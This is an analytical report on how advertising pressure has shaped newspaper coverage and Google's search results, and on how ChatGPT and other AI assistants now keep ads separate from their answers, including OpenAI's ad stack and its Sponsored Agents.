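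The more a carmaker had advertised in a newspaper over the previous two years, the less likely the paper was to report its recalls, and the fewer articles it published when it did. This pattern was stronger for more dangerous defects and for recalls of many vehicles, which readers had most reason to know about. It was strongest at small newspapers that carried ads from local dealers.

Since the advertising came first, it cannot have been a reaction to how the paper covered the recall. A carmaker might still have spent years favouring papers with gentle motoring reporters, so the timing doesn't fully rule out reverse causation. Readers' tastes are an unlikely explanation, because people who owned a recalled make wanted more coverage. Beattie and colleagues also found what they call only suggestive evidence that less coverage of recalls went with more fatal accidents. If that is right, this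 omission did readers far more harm than a mediocre mutual fund would.

### Omissions and gentler wording

Advertisers could have gained all of these advantages without anyone printing a false statement. The smoking and recall studies counted missing articles, Gurun and Butler measured tone, and the personal finance magazines chose advertisers' funds from many plausible ones. None of these researchers checked articles for errors, so their work can't show how often advertisers got a paper to print something untrue. But omitting a story is safer for a publisher than printing a false claim, because readers who never hear about a recall don't know they have anything to complain about.

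Rules about how journalists judge products may not cover which products they choose to judge. Reuter and Zitzewitz describe an earlier study by Reuter of Wine Spectator, a magazine that says its critics taste wines blind. Reuter found that the magazine scored advertisers' wines slightly higher, even after he accounted for their scores in Wine Advocate, which takes no ads. About half of the difference came from the magazine selectively retasting advertisers' wines, which it could do even if the critics never knew whose wine they were tasting.

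Reporters may favor advertisers without noticing it or being told to. A former reporter at one of the personal finance magazines told Reuter and Zitzewitz that reporters commonly searched a database for funds that met certain criteria, then chose among the results partly by whether they knew someone senior at the company whom they could quote. Staff from large advertisers often made a point of meeting reporters when visiting the magazine on business. A reporter could therefore follow this procedure honestly and still recommend more advertisers' funds.

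A reader would struggle to notice any of this. Reuter and Zitzewitz had seven years of data and about 500 recommendations from Money magazine, but they could estimate the funds' annual performance only to within about a percentage point. Someone who bought two or three of the funds would have learned almost nothing about the quality of the magazine's advice.

### When the firewall held

The Wall Street Journal took more than twice as much money from fund companies as Money did, but that money was a much smaller share of its advertising revenue, so it could afford to lose a fund company. This suggests that a firewall is stronger when a publication has many kinds of advertisers and doesn't depend heavily on any of them. Warner and colleagues' results also support this, since the share of revenue from cigarette ads predicted silence about smoking better than the presence of those ads did.

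The comparison of newspapers and magazines is weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because it covers five publications that differ in much more than their advertisers. The Journal column mostly reported news about funds and rarely advised readers what to buy, so a mention there may have been less useful to advertisers. This objection is weaker for the Times column, which profiled a single fund each week. In the year after a profile, investors added money equal to about 15% of the fund's assets, roughly twice the effect of a recommendation in the magazines. Fund companies had plenty to gain from influencing that column, but Reuter and Zitzewitz found no sign that they did.

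Reputation may have helped. Reuter and Zitzewitz suggest that the two newspapers had more reputation to lose, and that journalists who particularly dislike changing their work to suit advertisers may avoid publications where the temptation is greater. They tested neither idea. Reputation protects readers only if they can eventually discover that the advice was biased, which is difficult with mutual funds.

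Beattie and colleagues found less bias towards carmakers where newspapers competed with one another for readers, perhaps because leaving out a recall is riskier when a rival may print it. Competition for advertising had the opposite effect. When Craigslist and similar sites took classified revenue, newspapers depended more on their remaining advertisers and became easier to influence.

Subscription income should protect a newspaper as classified income did, because both come from people who do not need favourable articles. None of these studies directly measured the effect of subscription income. Having no advertisers removes their influence but does not guarantee good advice. The US stock funds recommended by Consumer Reports, which takes no advertising, did slightly worse than similar funds, although the difference was no longer clear once Reuter and Zitzewitz adjusted for risk.

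If the same pattern holds for AI companies, a company with many subscribers and advertisers from many industries would have less reason to change its answers to suit advertisers than one that relied on advertising from a few large retailers. Total advertising revenue would be a poor guide to the risk of biased answers.

### Advertising as a source of independence

A newspaper without advertising still needs money, and whoever supplies it may want something in return. Petrova (2011) argues in *Newspapers and Parties* that advertising helped free the American press from political parties. In the early 1880s, most American newspapers were officially affiliated with the Republicans or the Democrats. Parties rewarded their newspapers with inside information and public contracts to print new laws. Brooklyn, for example, allowed up to $100,000 (about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars) for these contracts,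 to be split among four party newspapers. In return, the parties expected obedience. When the Detroit Free Press refused to support the Democratic presidential candidate in 1872, its editor had to raise money to buy out a co-owner who disagreed.

Petrova's 2009 working paper covers 7,319 newspapers between 1880 and 1885, using a directory that listed their advertising rates, circulation and politics. Newspapers were more likely to call themselves independent in places where advertising was more profitable. An increase in advertising profitability of one standard deviation, a common measure of typical variation, raised the probability by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points. The effect is modest, but Petrova calculates that rising advertising rates account for about a third of the growth in independent papers over the period. New papers were also more likely to start out independent where advertising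 paid well.

Here too the cause could run the other way, since independent papers might have been able to charge more for ads. To address this, Petrova uses restrictions on outdoor advertising, which cities began to impose after the makers of a patent medicine caused a scandal in 1873 by painting their slogan on a rock near Niagara Falls. In Massachusetts, these restrictions made newspaper space more attractive to advertisers for reasons that had little to do with party politics. This method also links advertising to independence, but the estimated effect is 44 to 73 percentage points, many times the main result. Petrova thinks measurement error probably explains the difference, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

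Advertising revenue alone did not make newspapers independent. County capitals had higher advertising rates than other towns in the same county but fewer independent newspapers, probably because local officials there had more printing contracts to hand out. Petrova calls a newspaper independent if no political party controlled what its editor printed. An independent editor could still be biased, or could go easy on the makers of patent medicines. Her evidence therefore doesn't contradict the studies of cigarettes and cars, which concern influence by advertisers rather than parties.

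Advertising also pays for reporting. In *Financial News Production*, Hu (2024) compared what different news organisations published about the same company and found that changes in advertising revenue affected both the quantity and quality of the news. Losing advertisers can therefore leave readers worse informed, even if the remaining journalists have complete editorial freedom.

Advertising protects newspapers from politicians less well when the government buys it. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (2011) examined the front pages of Argentina's four main newspapers between 1998 and 2007. When monthly government advertising in a newspaper rose by one standard deviation, coverage of the government's corruption scandals fell by about a quarter of a front page per month. The result holds after adjusting for differences between newspapers, differences between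 scandals, and each paper's relationship with each president. These adjustments don't rule out the possibility that the government shifted its advertising from month to month to reward newspapers that had already reduced their coverage.

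## What happened when search engines separated ads from results?

A search engine is a closer precedent for an AI assistant than a newspaper is, because software produces the unpaid content in both. Engineers build and adjust a ranking system, which orders web pages for searches that no editor reads. Google has sold ads alongside its search results since 2000 and maintains that the ads do not affect the ranking.

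### The founders' prediction

Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page were doctoral students at Stanford when they described their prototype search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998). In an appendix, they predicted that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype ranked a study of how phone calls distract drivers among its top results for "cellular phone" because of the links to it from other pages. They thought a search engine that sold phone ads would struggle to justify that result to its advertisers.

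The crudest form of bias was selling the top places in search results. The search engine OpenText reportedly did this, caused an uproar and soon stopped being a serious competitor. Brin and Page thought the market would tolerate subtler methods. A search company could slightly raise the scores of friendly businesses and slightly lower those of its competitors, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

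A search company could also profit from its own failures. Brin and Page noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad tied to that search, and a better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary. The search engine's owner therefore had less reason to fix the problem, even if nobody had caused it on purpose.

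Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and based in academia, but they turned Google into a company later that year.

### Selling the ranking openly

Another new search engine, GoTo (later renamed Overture), made advertising part of its ranking. Websites bid against one another for places in its results, according to InternetNews' *And Now, a Pay-to-Play Search Directory* (1998). If Ford outbid Chevrolet for the word "automobiles", Ford's site came first. Entrepreneur's *Pay To Play* explains that GoTo listed the highest bidders first, then sites chosen by its editors, and non-paying sites last. GoTo also displayed what each company had paid.

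GoTo's chief executive, Jeffrey Brewer, defended the system in ClickZ's *And Now, a Pay-to-Play Search Directory*. He argued that other search engines either counted keywords blindly or relied on a few overworked editors, so it was better to let the market decide what was relevant. His argument has some force, because a company that pays for visitors has little reason to buy places in searches unrelated to its business. But bids reflect what a website can earn from a visitor, and publishing a study of distracted drivers brings in no sales. Entrepreneur advised readers to try the same search elsewhere and compare the results.

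GoTo was at least candid about payment. Users who saw the price beside a link could discount its ranking, as readers can discount a labeled advertorial. GoTo did not need a firewall because it did not claim that its top results were independent.

### Google's arrangement

Google kept the auction but applied it only to ads. Its ranking system orders web pages by estimated relevance and quality, while a separate auction determines which ads appear and what advertisers pay. Buying an ad should not change where a company's unpaid link ranks.

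Separate teams run Google's search and ads systems. Jerry Dischler, a senior Google ads executive, described this in court as "church and state separation", the phrase journalists use. He testified that the search team does not use data from the ads team in its ranking, according to extracts Google gave to Search Engine Roundtable. But the search team tells the ads team what it is developing. Google's firewall therefore restricts only what passes from ads to search, like the one OpenAI needs.

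The remaining protection was the visual separation of ads from results. For years, many of Google's text ads on desktop ran down the right side of the page, where users could ignore them while reading the results. In February 2016, Google stopped showing text ads there and put them above and below the results instead (Chew, 2016, *Google Has Quietly Changed How You See Ads On Its Site*). Users now had to scroll past any ads at the top to reach the first organic result.

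Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results* shows how the ads also came to look more like results, step by step.

| Date | How Google marked text ads |
|---|---|
| Before 2007 | Blue background |
| 2007–2013 | Usually a yellow background, with spells of green and violet |
| 2014 | No coloured background, and a small yellow "Ad" label on each ad |
| 2016 | A green label, matching the web addresses in both ads and results |
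| 2017 | Green lettering on white, with a thin green border |
| 2019 | A plain black "Ad" on phones, with no border |
| 2020 | The same label on desktop computers |

The 2020 version also put each website's small logo beside its organic results, in the same position as the word "Ad" on ads. Users complained so strongly that Google began testing alternatives almost immediately.

Google gave reasons other than revenue for these changes. One of its executives said the green label reduced the number of colours on a crowded phone screen. The company also reported that most users in tests of the 2019 design found it easier to identify websites, and more than two-thirds could scan the results faster. Neither finding shows that users could tell an ad from a result. Most of the fading happened after the Federal Trade Commission asked search engines in 2013 for clearer shading or borders, a request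 they mostly ignored or met with minimal changes, according to Search Engine Land's *Ad Demarcations In Search Engine Results Have Become More Muted*.

Google has since partly reversed the fading of its ad labels. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads label is now a bold black text Sponsored label* reported that Google had replaced "Ad" with a bold "Sponsored" on its own line. More recently, Google announced a larger "Sponsored results" heading that stays on screen as users scroll, with a button to hide the text ads beneath it. Google says it never shows more than four text ads in a group. The coloured background has not returned, and Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* treats its disappearance as a warning about OpenAI's promise to keep ads "visually separated" from ChatGPT's answers.

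### The 2019 code yellow

The US Justice Department sued Google in 2020 for illegally maintaining a monopoly in search, and the trial made public some of the company's internal arguments about advertising. In early 2019 Google was likely to miss its quarterly forecast for search revenue. On 5 February Dischler and a colleague declared a "code yellow", Google's term for a problem that needs urgent attention.

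Fisher and Dischler blamed slow growth in the number of searches, late launches of changes meant to raise revenue, and weak spending by some types of advertiser in their e-mail *Search revenue code yellow* (2019). They asked the search team and the team behind Chrome, Google's web browser, to find out why searches were growing more slowly than forecast. They wanted only a small group to know, partly because the figures were confidential and partly because, they wrote, "We also pride ourselves in not asking our teams to worry about revenue".

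The leaders of the search team were already worrying about it. A few days earlier, the finance side had asked them to aim for two million more daily users in the United States and a million more in Germany. In the e-mail thread *Getting ridiculous*, Gomes, Fox and Thakur (2019) discussed how to respond. Shashi Thakur, who led much of search engineering, did not want to commit to the target and wrote, "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads." He compared Google to a mall that helps shoppers find things quickly, so that they look at fewer products on each visit but come back more often. That would look disappointing to anyone judging the mall by this quarter's sales.

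Nick Fox, the head of product for search, tried to explain the ads team's frustration. He compared Google to a factory where the ads team was responsible for the price of the widgets and the search team for the quantity, and wrote that the ads team thought the search team was not doing its share. He still preferred the search team's approach. The ads team's methods had brought strong revenue growth, but also "2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries".

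Ben Gomes, the head of search, replied that they were "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help investigate a loss of searches but not a loss of revenue, though he said he could be persuaded either way.

The ads team met its targets after seven weeks. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran the ads business, credited "heroic" work that had raised more revenue from existing searches. But he told Gomes that search volume was still weak and the plan for the year would "need drastic steps on the query side".

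Gomes was annoyed and drafted a reply, which he does not believe he sent. He pointed out that Google could easily increase searches by making its product worse, such as by turning off spelling correction so that people had to search again. He also warned that using the number of searches to decide which changes to launch would have "a subtly bad effect" even if Google rejected the obviously bad ideas.

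Testifying for Google in October 2023, Gomes played down the exchange. He said he had written the e-mails in moments of frustration, during a dispute about how to set a joint target, and that Google would never have turned off spelling correction. He also said the ads team wanted to keep users for the long run as much as he did. Google eventually stopped counting searches and counted "semantic user needs" instead. Under this measure, someone who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" has one need, so making that person search twice doesn't raise the count.

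The new measure addressed Gomes's main objection, evidence that the search team could still resist. But the search team had negotiated the measure with the ads team. A newsroom that negotiated its definition of a successful article with the sales department would have a fairly weak firewall, even if the definition was sensible.

Gomes left the job about a year later. Until then, the heads of search and ads had reported separately to Google's chief executive, but Raghavan took over both departments, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023).

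### What the court found about prices

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used exclusive distribution agreements to illegally maintain monopolies in general search and in the text ads that accompany it (summarised in U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quotes his finding that Google had charged more for those ads than it could have in a competitive market. Google had also made the ads worse for advertisers by giving them less information about the searches that triggered their ads and no longer letting them opt out of keyword matching, which shows ads on searches related to the words they chose.

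According to Digiday, Dischler had testified that Google tends not to tell advertisers about pricing changes, which could raise prices by as much as 10% in some cases. These findings concern harm to advertisers and do not establish that an advertiser bought a better place in the organic results.

They may even help explain why Google could leave its ranking alone. A company that can quietly raise its prices can cover a revenue shortfall without changing the results, and Raghavan's "heroic" work in 2019 seems to have been something like this. An AI company that faces more competition for advertisers might not have that option.

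### Favouring its own service

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for skewing its search results in favour of its own comparison shopping service. Such services let people compare a product's prices at different online shops. Google showed its own service prominently at the top of the results, while its ranking system pushed rival services down the list but exempted Google's. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

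This is self-preference, a different fault from selling influence to advertisers. It resembles Brin and Page's fear that a search engine would subtract points from its competitors. The arrangement also increased Google's advertising income, because merchants paid for clicks on its shopping listings, but the case was not about merchants buying better places in the organic results. A rule against advertisers' influence would not have prevented the self-preference. An assistant's owner could likewise keep every promise about ads and still steer mattress buyers towards its own shopping service.

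### Did advertising change the ranking?

After Gomes testified, a Google spokesperson told reporters that neither the company's ads systems nor the ads shown for a search affect the organic results. Google repeated this in April 2024, when Ed Zitron, who writes a technology newsletter, accused Raghavan of forcing Gomes out and making search worse to increase revenue.

Zitron's case relies heavily on timing. Google changed its ranking system in March 2019, as the code yellow was ending, and Zitron argued that the update sent visitors back to low-quality sites that earlier updates had suppressed. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google called this "baseless speculation" and said the update was meant to improve quality. In Where's Your Ed At's *In Response To Google*, Zitron replied that Dischler's e-mails showed he was willing to suggest undoing changes to search. The e-mails are evidence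 of pressure, but they do not show that the March update was a response to it. Gomes's departure a year later also does not show that Raghavan pushed him out.

Complaints that Google's results have got worse do not settle the matter either. According to TechSpot's *Who is Prabhakar Raghavan*, researchers at Leipzig University and other German institutions studied search quality but did not identify what caused the decline. They also found that Google did better than Bing and DuckDuckGo in several areas, but those search engines carry ads too, so the comparison cannot show what an ad-free search engine would have returned.

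The evidence that advertising affected the page around the results is stronger. MediaPost's *Emails Show Google Ads, Search, Chrome Execs Plotting To Boost Revenue* reports that in 2019 the search team worked with Dischler's group to speed up the launch of a new mobile layout, aiming for the end of May to help that quarter's revenue. This was probably the redesign that introduced the plain black "Ad" label, since Google launched that redesign the same month.

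Google's denial is credible on direct influence. Dischler supported it under oath, and the e-mails about the code yellow contain no request to move an advertiser up the results. But the denial would be literally true even if the indirect influence that worried Gomes had changed the ranking, because that influence could have worked without any data from the ads systems.

The ban on paid ranking therefore seems to have held better than the visual separation between ads and results. Selling a place in the results is a specific act, which engineers can recognise and lawyers can ask about in court. Google had no equally clear rule about how different an ad had to look, so designers could remove a border one year and a colour the next. This comparison may overstate how well the ban held, however, because anyone with old screenshots can document a fading label, while users could not see a small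 ranking bonus for friendly companies.

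## How do AI assistants separate ads from answers today?

ChatGPT's first ads looked much like Google's early ones. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) described a sponsored link with a small picture at the bottom of the chat. He thought OpenAI was copying Google's launch of 25 years earlier and expected the format to become far more sophisticated. Seven months later, OpenAI was testing ads that open a conversation with an advertiser's own AI agent.

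### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

ChatGPT shows ads to logged-in adults on its Free and Go plans, the latter of which cost $8 a month in January 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans have no ads, nor do accounts for businesses and schools. OpenAI was still limiting ads to Free and Go in October, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场 覆盖国家总数增至89个* (2026).

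Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day. When OpenAI launched the ads, it offered this option only on the Free plan, so Go subscribers who wanted to avoid ads had to upgrade or switch to Free. OpenAI also promised that during the test it would not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom its software predicts to be minors. Minors who don't disclose their age could still see ads if the software misjudges it. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the ads in practice.

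### What OpenAI promises users

OpenAI groups its principles under five headings. "Mission alignment" is the argument that ads pay for wider access to AI. "Answer independence" covers the promise that ads do not influence answers, and that they are labelled and visually separate from them. "Conversation privacy" means advertisers cannot see a user's chats, chat history, memories or personal details. Under "choice and control", users can dismiss an ad, find out why they saw it, look through the ads they have seen, delete their ad data and turn personalisation off.

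The fifth heading, "long-term value", is the vaguest. In the February launch post, it introduces a passage about ads helping people discover products they will love. The January announcement made a firmer commitment, quoted in The Digital Voice's *Ads are coming to ChatGPT. Do brands want in?*: "We prioritise user trust and user experience over revenue". OpenAI does not seem to have dropped this commitment, since it described the February test as putting its January principles into practice. But outsiders would find it hard to catch the company breaking it, because almost any decision that raises revenue can also be defended as good for users. A promise to keep chats private from advertisers is clearer, since advertisers either can read them or cannot.

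OpenAI also promised at launch that ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Applying this rule takes judgement. Someone who asks which mattress to buy because their back hurts every morning is shopping, but is also describing a health problem. If the ad system classifies the conversation as being about health, a mattress maker can't advertise there.

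The rules on what companies can advertise have been less stable. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI was accepting some ads for health and financial products. It had changed its rules four times since March, so a user who read them in March could not rely on them in August. Accepting these ads doesn't necessarily contradict the launch promise, because OpenAI could accept an ad for vitamins and still keep it out of a conversation about an illness.

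### What advertisers receive

At launch, OpenAI told advertisers only how many people in total had seen their ads and how many had clicked. In May it added ways to measure what people do after clicking (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). One is a pixel, a piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports events such as purchases. The advertiser still receives only combined results, but OpenAI learns which kinds of ads lead to sales and uses this to improve its ad matching.

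ChatGPT advertisers cannot find out which questions brought up their ads, and OpenAI has no plans to provide reports on individual prompts. According to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, the ad system writes its own search queries from each conversation, and advertisers can't see those either. Judge Mehta treated the loss of similar information as a harm to advertisers in the Google case, but withholding it in ChatGPT protects users, who may have written something far more personal than a search query.

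Hiding answers from advertisers may also help protect the firewall. The car dealers who boycotted the San Jose Mercury News had read the article that offended them. A mattress maker that cannot see the answer above its ad has less to complain about, although it could still ask ChatGPT about its mattresses and object to the reply.

Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*, writes that a small group of advertisers chosen for a trial can now get outside "brand safety" reports. These usually show a company whether its ads have appeared beside material that might embarrass it. They do not test whether the advertiser has influenced the assistant's answers, which is what a user would want to know.

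### From a question to an ad

In October 2026 OpenAI published an account of its ad stack, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises. Suppose someone on ChatGPT's free plan writes that they sleep on their side and need a mattress by Friday for up to $800. While one system generates the reply, the ad stack looks for an ad to put below that reply.

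The ad stack begins by turning the conversation into search queries, which might include "mattress for side sleepers, fast delivery". It also produces embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts about similar things have similar numbers, so an ad for a "bed in a box" can match the conversation even if it never uses the word "mattress". Comparing the conversation with every ad would be slow, so the ad stack uses an index that quickly finds ads with similar numbers but may miss a few good matches.

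A language model also reads the chat and picks candidate ads. OpenAI has given this model extra training for the job, and Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that it interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation. For example, it could take into account that the user rejected foam mattresses two messages earlier, which a keyword match on the latest message would miss.

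The candidates then go through checks for eligibility, relevance and engagement. Further filters apply the advertisers' targeting choices and OpenAI's policies, keep each campaign within its budget, spread its spending over time and remove duplicates. An auction sets the placement and the price. The language model can nominate an ad but does not set either.

A final check can block an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late to display. If the ad passes, ChatGPT places it below the reply, and a different model writes a neutral introduction for it.

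In February, OpenAI told users that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant ad first. It did not mention the auction. Relevance still counts, because an irrelevant ad should fail the earlier check, but a user who remembers that explanation might not realise that price also matters.

Advertisers first paid for every thousand times ChatGPT displayed an ad, and since May they have also been able to pay only when somebody clicks. Payment by the click gives OpenAI a reason to care how often people click. At $2 a click, an ad that gets one click per hundred views earns OpenAI $20 per thousand views, while an ad at $1 a click that gets three clicks per hundred views earns $30. By August most campaigns either paid by the click or used bids aimed at a later result, such as a sale, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

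Falling prices may have encouraged the change. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* describes a leaked sales presentation from March that offered a thousand views for as little as $15, a quarter of the launch price.

### What the separation keeps apart

OpenAI's ad system reads the conversation, but the company says nothing from that system influences the answer. Asad Awan, one of its advertising executives, told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

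The design partly supports this claim. EconoTimes reports that the services, models and code that handle advertising are separate from those that generate replies, so ChatGPT can still answer if the ad system is slow or has stopped working. If a reply never waits for the ad system, it cannot depend on which ad will appear below it. That would rule out the simplest form of direct influence, in which the company picks a sponsor and then gives the model the sponsor's text to use in its answer.

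It is less clear what happens on the next turn. If the user asks a second question after the mattress ad appears, the answering model rereads the conversation, and separate code does not by itself establish whether that conversation includes the ad. OpenAI's promise implies that the ad should not influence the answer, but it does not specify what the model receives as input.

The separation is still stronger than a newsroom's in one respect. An editor and a sales manager who have agreed not to discuss an article can break that agreement in private. At OpenAI, someone would have to connect two separate systems, and other engineers could notice. But even with separate code, revenue pressure like that on Google's search team could still affect how a company trains its model or which version it launches.

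The introduction above the ad is hard to classify as either advertising or answer. An OpenAI model writes it, not the advertiser, and OpenAI describes it as neutral. But it appears only because somebody bought the ad, so it isn't part of the organic answer. A newspaper would face a similar problem if its reporters wrote a polite sentence above every advertisement, even if every sentence were accurate. Users have just read an answer in ChatGPT's voice, and they may take the introduction for a continuation of it unless the label clearly covers both the introduction and the ad.

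### How much money is involved

OpenAI announced on 31 August that its ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. This figure projects recent revenue over a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned $1 billion from ads. Ads were then available in more than 40 countries. By 21 October they were available in 89, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns since the launch, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

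The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because the October total counts everyone who had ever run a campaign, including those who had stopped. The Information also gives the number of countries as 83 instead of 89, but its September figure of 63 plus the 26 new countries makes 89.

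Advertising remains a small part of OpenAI's income. According to The Digital Voice, chief financial officer Sarah Friar said that annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. Ads at the August rate equal about 5% of that, and their share is smaller if other revenue has grown since. Most revenue comes from subscribers and from businesses that pay to use the models, who have no stake in an advertiser's reputation.

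OpenAI could afford to lose these advertisers, as The Wall Street Journal could afford to lose its fund companies, and that should help the firewall. Having many advertisers should also help, though less if a few big retailers do most of the spending. OpenAI says small and medium-sized businesses supply a "material share" of its ad revenue but does not give the figure.

The share could rise quickly, however. Ads went from nothing to their August rate in under 200 days, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. OpenAI changed its mind because it needed money, and it could be tempted to do so again.

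### Who fills the ad space

Like many news sites, OpenAI works with outside ad companies, but it has kept more control. It added Magnite and PubMatic to help fill unused ad space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers use those companies' software to set budgets, place bids and upload ads. OpenAI still decides which ads appear and where, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026).

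OpenAI can't blame an ad network for a bad ad as easily as a newspaper can. But since May, businesses have been able to sign up and upload ads themselves, and no editor could vet the ads of 100,000 advertisers the way The New York Times once vetted its own. The quality of the ads therefore depends mostly on how well OpenAI's policy filters work.

### Ads that look more like answers

The first ads in ChatGPT had a headline, a short description, an image and a link. Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT* describes new versions, including an upright format that could allow three or four ads side by side. In October OpenAI introduced larger visual ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating a picture, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that they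 will first appear in a US test. A user waiting for a picture has nothing else to look at, which makes the ad more valuable and harder to ignore. The ad is also fairly easy to recognise, because there is no answer yet to confuse it with.

Changes to the wording of ads may matter more. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can rewrite an advertiser's headline, resize its images, change which page the ad links to and translate the text to make the ad more relevant. Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* (2026) reports that OpenAI turned these changes on by default, though advertisers can opt out.

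An ad that began as "Premium hybrid mattresses" might then reach the side sleeper as "A mattress for side sleepers under $800". The new version is probably more useful, but it also sounds more like the answer above it, because software has tailored both to the same question. In an interview published as *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, one of OpenAI's advertising leaders said the company wants its ads to be "very native". Critics of The Atlantic's Scientology article objected to this kind of blending.

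OpenAI can truthfully say that this doesn't change the organic answer. But as ads look more like answers, users depend more on the label to tell them apart. OpenAI promises to separate ads visually but doesn't specify a typeface, colour or minimum distance, so its labels could become less noticeable, as Google's did.

### Sponsored Agents

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which go further by turning the ad into a conversation. When a user clicks the ad, ChatGPT opens a chat with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. The user can ask about the product, compare options and go on to the company's website.

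Juozas Kaziukėnas had already noticed the format in late July, as a campaign type called "Agent" in OpenAI's tools for advertisers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* (2026). Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026) describes the setup. OpenAI's software first reads the company's website and builds a profile of the business, including common customer questions. The company then adds its own instructions, a product list, connections to live information such as stock levels, and forms that collect customers' details.

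Those instructions give the advertiser the influence that answer independence forbids in ChatGPT's own replies. A mattress maker can tell its agent to praise its mattresses, but the user knows who is sponsoring the chat, as with a labeled advertorial.

OpenAI labels chats with sponsored agents as ads and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversation, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026). If the separation works as described, a mattress company's agent can't read what the user told ChatGPT about their back, and ChatGPT won't later repeat the agent's sales talk as its own advice.

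The user may find the two conversations harder to keep apart because they have just been getting impartial help from ChatGPT by typing questions in the same app. Someone who asks the agent "Is this the best one for me?" is asking a salesperson for advice, and a label at the top of the chat has to keep that clear throughout the conversation. Unlike a printed advertorial, an agent can also answer each customer differently, so a false claim about a competitor's mattress might appear in only one chat.

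The agents also complicate the promise that advertisers receive only combined figures. A customer who fills in one of the forms gives the advertiser personal details. The customer chooses to do so, as they would on the company's website, but someone who has read the promise might not expect a chat inside ChatGPT to work differently.

### What other companies do

No other company's arrangement matches OpenAI's exactly. Companies can change these policies at short notice, so the table gives the date of each one.

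| Assistant | Arrangement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Labeled ads below answers on the cheapest plans, with Sponsored Agents in testing | October 2026 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Ads below answers, with an "ad voice" that explains their relevance | 2024 |
| AI Mode (Google) | Tests of ads below and within answers | May 2025 |
| Gemini app (Google) | No ads and no current plans for them | January 2026 |
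| Meta AI | Conversations help to target ads on Meta's other services | December 2025 |
| Rufus (Amazon) | Sponsored suggestions in a shopping assistant | 2024 |
| Grok (xAI) | A plan to let companies pay to appear in suggestions | August 2025 |
| Perplexity | No ads, after an earlier trial | February 2026 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | No ads | February 2026 |

Microsoft's "ad voice" closely resembles OpenAI's neutral introduction. Copilot finishes its answer, then adds a short passage connecting the ad to the conversation. This makes the change of subject less abrupt, but it also makes the assistant the ad's presenter, like a radio host reading a sponsor's message.

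Google treats its two assistants differently. In 2025, it announced that it would test ads in AI Mode, a version of Google Search that replies in prose, and that some of them would appear inside the reply. Even if every ad were labeled, placing ads there would weaken the kind of visual boundary between ads and answers that OpenAI has promised to keep. Goldman notes that Google denied having any current plans for ads in its other assistant, the Gemini app, two days before OpenAI announced its own plans for ads. The denial covers only current plans, so Google could still add ads to Gemini later.

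Meta can profit from its assistant without showing ads alongside its answers. Since December 2025, except in some regions, it has used people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the ads and posts they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking might later see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to target ads. A rule requiring ads to be labeled would do little here, because the assistant's reply contains no ad. Meta could still gain from an assistant that encourages people to reveal what they want to buy.

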